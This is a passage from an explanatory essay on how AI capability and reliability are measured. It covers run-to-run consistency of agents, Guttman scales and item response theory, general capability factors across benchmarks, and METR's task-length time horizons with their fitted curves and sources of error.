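GPT-6.2 Astra's kappa works out at about 0.96 on the mug exam and 0.47 on the working days, so one model can be almost binary on one kind of item and clearly graded on another. This is probably partly because several things have to go right in a working day. A day has 5.7 checks on average, and the three strongest agents pass about 90% of them. If the checks were independent, these agents would succeed on about 55% of days (0.9 to the power 5.7), and they actually succeed on about 60%.

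More reasoning also had a different effect on the working days than on the mug exam. On the exam, it turned "sometimes" into "always". On the working days, it raised GPT-6.2 Astra's shares of both "always" and "sometimes" and lowered its share of "never". Kappa, if anything, went down, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Across the nine models that Barres and colleagues ran at two levels of effort, more reasoning led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer cases of doing something forbidden.

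Retrying can't fix the second kind of failure, in which the system does something the job ruled out. If it sends an email it shouldn't have, for example, the email has already gone out by the time anyone can try again. GPT-6.2 Astra had mixed results on 32 days, and on 16 of them an attempt failed in this way.

The 50% was measured on days that are harder than a random sample of office work, because Barres and colleagues accepted a day only after at least one of four trial models had failed it at least once. It also lacks a good human comparison. Professionals who did the same jobs without AI help fully succeeded on only 6.2% of days, but they were new to the company and had a clock running eight times faster than normal.

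An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so inconsistency might disappear as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in the limit but argue that current agents are far from it, and that people keep moving on to harder tests. The results above fit their argument. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds almost every time on easy questions but is still far from doing so on tasks that amount to a day's work.

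### Why a stable average proves little

Repeated benchmark runs often give nearly the same score, which can look like evidence of consistency. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested agents on business software such as ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests. They repeated all 330 ServiceNow items three times with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on whether the agent used a command line, a browser or a fixed set of tools.

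But luck averages out over 330 items. If an agent had the same success rate *p* on every item, as B does, the standard deviation of its average would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{330}}$$

This comes to between 1.9 and 2.7 points for these agents' success rates, so even an agent that was as erratic as possible on each item would get almost the same score every time. The measured spread is smaller, which suggests that these agents are also somewhere between A and B, although three runs are very few for estimating a spread.

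The same caution applies when two agents succeed on different items. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the command-line agent solved 55 ServiceNow items that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the command-line agent failed. Choosing the better agent for each item would have raised success from about 73% to 89.1%. Bechard and colleagues treat 89.1% as the upper limit for combining the two. Keeping the better of two runs of the same agent on each item would probably produce some of that gain too.

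### Where the variation comes from

A model's results can vary between runs even when it doesn't choose words at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and results still varied. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of operations and on how many other requests they are handling, and a tiny difference early in a long task can change what the model does later.

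In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used a test called OSWorld to study agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent built on GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved about 78% of items at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times, so it solved roughly 42% in some attempts but not others. For three smaller open models, the researchers then removed the randomness from word choice and the rounding differences that depend on other requests processed at the same time.

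| Model | All three attempts succeed, normal | All three succeed, randomness removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |

Two models became more reliable and one became less so. All three still succeeded more often on a single attempt than on three in a row, so some variation remained, presumably from the computer the agent was operating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of items on all three attempts when the desktop was unchanged, but 55.7% when two of the three attempts had cosmetic changes to the screen.

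A deterministic agent run on an identical computer each time would have a success rate of 0 or 1 on every item, but it could still fail as soon as a window moved. Removing the randomness would make its results binary without making it more dependable. The families in the mug exam illustrate the same point with questions that differ slightly.

Unclear instructions mattered more consistently. When an instruction allows several readings, an agent may choose a different one each time, and the grader accepts only one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what the grader would check. The share of items that the GPT-5 agent solved three times out of three rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.2% to 67.3%, and Kimi 2.5 only from 35.7% to 38.2%. Ordinary users are unlikely to see the full gain, because the rewriting drew on the grading program,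 and they may not know exactly what they want until they see it go wrong.

Some of the variation remained even with clear instructions, because agents also use different strategies from run to run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues extracted a plan from earlier attempts, told the agent which attempts had succeeded, and refined the plan once more after further attempts. This raised the GPT-5 agent from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude got worse after the first plan and ended at 66.2%, slightly below where it had started. They guess that Claude tends to solve these items by writing code, which changes things that don't show on the screen, so the plans missed part of what had gone wrong.

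## Whether tasks can be ranked from easy to hard on one scale

On short questions, GPT-6.2 Astra almost always either succeeds on every attempt or fails on every attempt, but we can't predict from this which questions it will fail. If capability were a threshold on a single scale of difficulty, each system would solve every question below its level and none above it. We could then predict each result from the system's level and the question's difficulty.

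### A perfect order and what breaks it

Results form a Guttman scale, which the sociologist Louis Guttman worked out in the 1940s, when the items can be ordered so that any system that solves one item also solves all the easier ones. You can then tell from a system's total score exactly which items it solved. In the invented results below, systems 1 to 3 fit a Guttman scale, but system 4 does not.

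| | Add two numbers | Count mugs | Solve a contest problem | Settle an open conjecture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| System 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| System 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| System 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Systems 3 and 4 have the same total but solve different items. Ranking the mugs as the hardest item would fit system 4 but not systems 2 and 3. An order that fits every system exists exactly when no two systems each solve an item that the other fails.

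Real agents cross, as the command-line and browser agents did in the business-software tests, but luck alone produces some of these crossings. If a system solves an easy item 80% of the time and a hard one 40% of the time, and attempts each once, it will fail the easy one and solve the hard one 8% of the time. A Guttman scale is therefore too strict for any system with success rates between 0 and 1.

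### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, keeps the single scale but allows for luck. It uses the logistic curve from earlier, with an ability *θ* for each system *i*, and a difficulty *b* and slope *a* for each item *j*:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a_j(\theta_i-b_j))}$$

As the slopes grow without limit, this turns into a Guttman scale.

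Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a computer estimates both from a table of successes and failures. It starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until they make the observed results about as probable as possible. Items that only strong systems tend to solve come out as hard, and systems that solve hard items come out as strong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used this method in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) to put questions from several mathematics benchmarks on one scale.

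The theory still implies that, as long as the slopes are positive, the system with the higher ability must have the higher success rate on every item. With slopes of 1, a system with ability 1 beats a system with ability 0 by 88% to 73% on an item of difficulty −1, and by 27% to 12% on an item of difficulty 2. On a single attempt, the weaker system can still pass an item that the stronger one fails. But if one system is reliably better at counting and the other at algebra, a single ability for each can't describe them.

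### One index for many benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the same curve to whole benchmarks. They collected 1,324 average scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models don't need to have been run on the same benchmarks to be compared, provided that other models link the benchmarks they were run on.

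On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts a score of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

One number per model fits the scores surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation, though these scores were used to make the estimates, so they are easier to predict than new ones. Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

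The slope of a benchmark curve, unlike the slope for a single item, mainly reflects how widely the items differ in difficulty. If a model solved every item below its level and none above it, its average score would still rise gradually as it improved, because it would pass the items one after another. A gentle slope is therefore no evidence that capability on any one item is graded.

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and has no maximum. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the index now uses seven more benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

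The 20 points between the two anchors don't represent a fixed quantity of capability. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The anchors fix the zero point and the unit, but the relative size of two gaps still depends on the assumed shape of the curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection to every current measure and compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The objection matters much less for the order of the models than for claims about how fast AI is improving.

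### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor to explain this. Similarly, AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

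Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, applies principal component analysis to the scores. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so it's close to a plain average of the benchmarks. Psychologists usually find a similar share, 40% to 60%, in human test results.

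The second component is only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce, and the rest look like noise. The second component gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 is at the opposite end. This fits the public impression that Anthropic concentrated on coding and agents.

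The half is a rough figure because many models had never been run on many of the benchmarks, and the analysis filled each gap with scores from similar cases. This may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Other studies have found different numbers of factors. According to the ADeLe Team, a research group that favours a different method, one 2023 study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found only one. The group blames the changing selection of models and the narrow range of tests.

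A general factor also depends on how different the models are to begin with. Suppose that a model's score on each test is the sum of a general level, with variance *G* across models, and an independent part for that test, with variance *E*. Any two tests then have a correlation of

$$\frac{G}{G+E}$$

If *E* is 1 and the models' general levels have a standard deviation of 2, because the models span many years, the correlation is 0.8. If the models were released close together and the standard deviation is 0.5, the same tests give a correlation of only 0.2. Epoch AI warns of this effect on its 0.73, because some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank GPT-2 below a model from 2025.

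There are at least two explanations for the factor. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers invest in improving them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in either world. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

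In the 2026 study of acceleration, the Capabilities Index, the mathematics scale and a measure of how long a task models can complete all rose faster once reasoning models arrived, and reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others. A fourth index, built from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that developers haven't focused on in training. If one ability determined performance on every task, the fourth index should have accelerated too. But it had only about a year of earlier data, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

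### When the easy items stayed unsolved

A good scale should also have an easy end where a strong system hardly ever fails. In 2024, language models seemed to have no such region. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, all released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks, each worded in 15 ways, were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. Each item's difficulty was the estimated percentage of ordinary people who would fail it, based on a survey of people's expectations.

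Almost all the models did worse on items that people found harder, so human difficulty did predict success. But models also failed some of the easiest items. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level on any task. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones, although it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. Models that could add numbers with dozens of digits might still fail to add 3913 and 92.

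These results are stronger evidence against a steep threshold than against a single scale. A gentle logistic curve would also produce some failures on easy tasks. So would a steep curve with a fixed lapse rate *λ*, where the success rate is (1 − *λ*) times the logistic value and never rises above 1 − *λ*. With a fixed lapse rate, a more capable model would solve more hard tasks but still fail on easy ones about as often, which is close to what GPT-4 showed.

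The models in that study didn't use long reasoning or outside tools. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but hand-picked examples can't show how often models fail. Larger tests measure this better. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored between 89% and 99% on five benchmarks that make only low demands, such as date arithmetic. The best current models also get nearly everything right on a single try at the mug exam, despite the way its makers selected the questions. The tests use different questions, so these results don't form a trend line. Still, leading models now rarely fail across large regions of easy text questions, so the 2024 finding no longer describes them. A model may still fail every time on a small number of easy items, many of them visual.

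### Eighteen scales instead of one

If one difficulty rating per item isn't enough, researchers can rate each item on several scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

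A classic false-belief test, in which someone moves a marble while its owner is away, might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Five people rated a sample of items using written guidelines. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with theirs, and it then rated 16,108 text items from 20 benchmarks.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only items whose demands on the other scales are no higher than their demand on that one. They fit a logistic curve to the model's success rates at each level and read off the level at which it succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3. It averages 62% on the relevant items. Filling the test with copies of the hardest items would lower that average to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

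Success fell steeply as tasks required more attention, and much more gently as they required more knowledge of social science. A model's knowledge of history, for example, probably has many small gaps, so the model can get an easy fact wrong and an obscure one right. The exact shapes of the curves are somewhat uncertain, because the method pulls every curve towards zero at level 20 and gives that artificial point half the total weight.

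The separate scales can explain results that look strange on a single scale. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) describe a small reasoning model with an ability of between 4.2 and 4.5 on three kinds of reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with reasoning demands of about 0 to 2, and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, where those demands reach 4 and 5. It also did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, than on the easy half of OlymMATH (59.1% against 61.8%). GPQA requires less reasoning, but it also requires scientific knowledge, which a small model has less of.

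To predict success, the researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 models, using items' demand ratings and whether that model had solved them, rather than simply comparing abilities with demands. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. A predictor that uses only the model's average accuracy gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

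| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Language model trained on the question text | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

On entirely unfamiliar benchmarks, the demand ratings still reached 0.75, and the other two predictors fell much further. The predicted probabilities were also accurate on average, with a typical error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on unfamiliar benchmarks. This is useful in practice, because ordinary item response theory can't place a new item until some systems have tried it. (GPT-4o was the most predictable model, and it had also done the rating, but it was the most predictable for the other two methods as well.)

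An AUROC of 0.75 still means that the predictor ranks a failure above a success one time in four. The drop on unfamiliar benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, which are the closest to today's systems. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge these models. The best of the 15 models, o1 from 2024, solved 84% of the items, so the scales need harder items before they are much use for assessing models that prove open conjectures.

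The results also don't show that 18 is the right number of scales. A set of just six predicted almost as well as all 18, and the scale for learning and abstraction overlaps heavily with two others. The main comparison doesn't include a rival predictor that uses a single difficulty rating per item, which would be the most direct test of one scale against many.

### How models can share one ranking and still be uneven

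The ADeLe Team, which develops these scales, argues that it's inconsistent to say both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that they are jagged. But the two claims are compatible, because a factor analysis identifies only the ways in which models differ from one another, not everything a model can do. As the team explains in the same post, an ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, can't show up as a factor.

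Take three invented models, with scores in standard deviations above or below the human average:

| Task | Old model | Newer model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.0 | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| Coding | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Visual puzzles | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Counting in photographs | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |

All four tasks rank the three models in the same order. Every correlation between tasks is 1, so a single general factor explains 100% of the variance between models. Yet each model is four standard deviations better at mathematics than at counting, relative to people, and each has a jaggedness index of 1.58. Principal component analysis does not detect this unevenness because it first subtracts each task's average over the models, which removes everything the models have in common.

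The two Gemini models that Morris and colleagues compared are a small real example. The newer model did better on both tests, so both tests give the same ranking, but both models did better relative to people in mathematics than in puzzles.

More generally, a model's score on a task has three parts besides the overall average:

$$z_{mt}=\text{average}+g_m+d_t+e_{mt}$$

Here *g* is how good model *m* is in general, *d* is how well models as a group do on task *t* compared with people, and *e* is what is specific to that model on that task, such as Claude's strength in agent work. A strong general factor means *g* varies much more than *e* across models. Jaggedness comes from *d* and *e*, not *g*. So however strong the general factor is, *d* can be large or small.

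The results of the mug exam suggest that models may agree fairly well on which items are hard, but in an order that people wouldn't recognise. A scale built only from models' results can rank the models well and predict which items another model will fail. It shouldn't be read as a scale of what people find hard, and adding a person to it can bring back the crossings that break a Guttman scale.

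## How success falls as tasks get longer

Difficulty can also be measured without running any model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

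A model's time horizon is a single point on the curve of success rate against task length. The rest of the curve is relevant to whether capability is graded, because a model with a 12-hour horizon might solve nearly every 4-hour task or fail a third of them.

### From a stopwatch to a horizon

The suite that METR used until the November update has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. If nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher usually estimates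 its length.

Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times according to a March 2026 note by METR, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits the logistic curve from earlier, with the logarithm of task length *t* as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon *h* as the ability:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(\ln h-\ln t))}=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *β* is the slope. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

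$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta},\qquad t_{80\%}=h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. METR means work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

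### One horizon, three curves

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is the same throughout a task. It is the many-steps arithmetic from earlier with very small steps. Success then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate:

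$$P=2^{-t/h}$$

Gus Hamilton later fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It has one extra parameter, *k*:

$$P=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

This is Ord's curve when *k* is 1, but when *k* is below 1 the hazard rate declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found values clustered around 0.6, at which the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed length doubles. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that Hamilton was probably right. He changed his mind because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well.

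The table works out the three curves for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| | Constant hazard | Declining hazard, *k* = 0.6 | Logistic, *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 94% | 86% | 82% |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 20 seconds |

So a user who needs the model to be right four times in five could give it tasks of nearly four hours under the first curve and little more than one hour under the third. (Some analyses measure length in doublings instead of natural logarithms. A slope of 0.6 per doubling is 0.87 in METR's formula and would put the 80% horizon at 2.4 hours, so slopes from different papers can't simply be swapped.)

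The two values of 0.6 in the table aren't the same quantity either. To match the slope of the Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 at the 12-hour mark, a logistic curve needs *β* = 2*k* ln 2, or about 0.83. That logistic curve has a 99% horizon of nearly three minutes, about five times the Weibull's 37 seconds. Ord gives a factor of 20 for the curves that Hamilton actually fitted. The logistic fits slightly better overall. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons. METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

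A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a declining hazard even if an agent doesn't make fewer mistakes as it works. METR scores only whether a run passed, and these hazard rates come from comparing tasks of different lengths, so they don't show whether the agent becomes more careful during a run. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 20% an hour on half of all tasks and 1% an hour on the other half. The average hazard starts at 10.5%. After ten hours, nearly 90% of the runs on hard tasks have failed, so most of the surviving runs are on easy ones, and the average hazard has fallen to about 3% even though the agent's failure rate on each kind of task is the same as at the start.

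The same caution applies to Ord's comparison with people, who have a *k* of about 0.37. With a 12-hour horizon, people would succeed on 31% of 48-hour tasks, against the agent's 20%, but on only 76% of one-hour tasks, against 86%. Ord takes this as a sign of an important difference in how people and agents fail. But part of the difference in *k* may arise because the human curve pools many contractors of differing skill. Mixing strong and weak workers lowers *k*, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

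### Half of the tasks, or each task half the time

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that a model solves half of them every time, like system A, or each of them half the time, like system B. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of solving each task, six attempts at the same task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time. GPT-5 was therefore much closer to A than to B.

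Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were unanimous, meaning that a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent and success depended only on a task's length, about 60% of the sets should have been unanimous, many of them because the task was far too easy or far too hard for the model.

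Success on a single task can also change quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.5 failed six of the publicly available tasks at least once. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, solved three of those six on every attempt and two more on over 80% of attempts. Opus 4.5 had never solved two of those five. Neither model ever solved the sixth.

The gentle slope of the overall curve must then come mostly from differences between tasks of the same length, because errors in the human times are too small to explain it alone. METR estimates that 80% of its listed task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. If every task had a sharp threshold and only errors of that size flattened the curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is little more than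 one hour. For sharp thresholds to produce that result, tasks with the same listed length would typically have to differ in difficulty by a factor of about 16. The time a person needs is therefore useful for predicting what a model can do across tasks that range from seconds to days, but not for predicting which of two three-hour tasks it will fail.

### How a better record can give a shorter horizon

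Models sometimes fail tasks that take a person a few minutes or less, and these failures have a surprisingly large effect on a 12-hour horizon. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, which heavily penalises curves that predict success on tasks the model fails. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% is penalised ten times as much as a failure on a task predicted at 50%. A few failures on trivial tasks therefore produce a flatter curve that predicts a lower success rate on short tasks. Because there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end, the flatter curve also stays high for longer. This raises the 50% horizon, while the lower predictions on short tasks reduce the 80% horizon.

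In a March 2026 note, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over 2 hours. The slope implied by those horizons rises from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

One remedy is a reliability ceiling of 99.5%, which acts like the lapse rate in the previous section. METR based the value loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. With this ceiling, an occasional slip is no longer strong evidence about the slope. For Opus 4.6, the ceiling lowers the 50% horizon modestly, to about 11 hours.

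Giving all models the same slope makes more difference. METR compared the methods by hiding one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the hidden family. The shared slope did best on both measures of error. Fitting a separate slope for each model can capture real differences between models, but it also fits chance variation, which seems to outweigh those differences with only some 230 tasks. Opus 4.5 may be an example. Its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average, so Ord expected it to have an unusually low, human-like *k*. Its estimated *k* was instead similar to that of the other agents. This puzzled him, though he suspected noise.

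With the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of just over 8 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes. These imply a *β* of 0.84, which makes the curve almost exactly as steep at its midpoint as Hamilton's curves with a *k* of 0.6. If all models share this slope, each model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and progress moves the whole curve towards longer tasks without making it steeper. The models of 2026 can do much longer tasks than those of 2023, but their success rate falls off about as gradually.

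### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, since a handful of them can determine a strong model's estimated time horizon. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. When METR excluded the tasks with public statements and solutions, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that the model hadn't trained on those tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation in the five public machine-learning tasks that caused most of the difference. Opus 4.6 may just be good at that kind of task, rather than having trained on these ones.

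In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update reduced this problem by adding much longer tasks. But according to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the update also made METR's reliance on estimated times a bigger problem.

Errors in estimated task length inflate the time horizons of the strongest models instead of cancelling out, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. METR tried to correct for this by adding more random error to the human completion times, measuring how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error.

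| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | After correcting for errors in human times |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12 hours | 7 h 38 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | about 11 hours | 7 h 4 min |
| Logistic with shared slope | just over 8 hours | 7 h 51 min |
| Weibull | about 11 hours | 6 h 49 min |

The correction narrows the gap between the four curves from several hours to about one. The shared slope hardly changes, which further supports it. METR warns against relying on the corrected figures, because the extrapolation is very uncertain and the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. In a cruder test, METR capped every task at 8 hours, and recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%.

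Another error works in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people who tried and failed raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in all of these variations. This makes sense, because an error that scales every task's length by the same factor also scales every horizon by that factor, which leaves the time between doublings unchanged. ErnestScribbler notes an exception that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

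### What a doubling is worth

According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that guess was much too low. The horizon of a working week reported in November is well above her guess, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

Models may not be improving steadily even if their time horizon doubles at a steady rate. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and allowed the relation between difficulty and the time humans take to be curved. Over most of the range, difficulty rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes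 to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

The bend mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, all the fitted curves are nearly the same. But nobody knows how success changes with task length beyond the longest tasks tested. If the curve flattens again at, for example, 100 hours, horizons could rise sharply without much change in the models. If it steepens, horizons could stop rising even while the models kept improving.

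Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their estimates of each model's general ability, which aren't in units of time, to fit METR's scale. The results were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's chart may therefore show which models are stronger, and by how much, better than it shows how long a task each one can do.

### Other kinds of work

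Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean this. Unlike most jobs, its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading. Models did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Across all economically valuable work, METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude.

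METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other domains, but in some of them the horizon hardly makes sense. On questions about videos, the time humans needed had little correlation with whether models succeeded, so there was no clear task length at which success fell to one half. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found the same weak correlation across a broad range of work tasks. They add that such tasks may still lie on a single scale of difficulty, though not one based on human time.

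Data from inside AI companies show that horizons can differ greatly between two kinds of work, even within software and research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) collected 80% horizons for the actual tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give their models. According to Faisal's summary, these are an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam compares them with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

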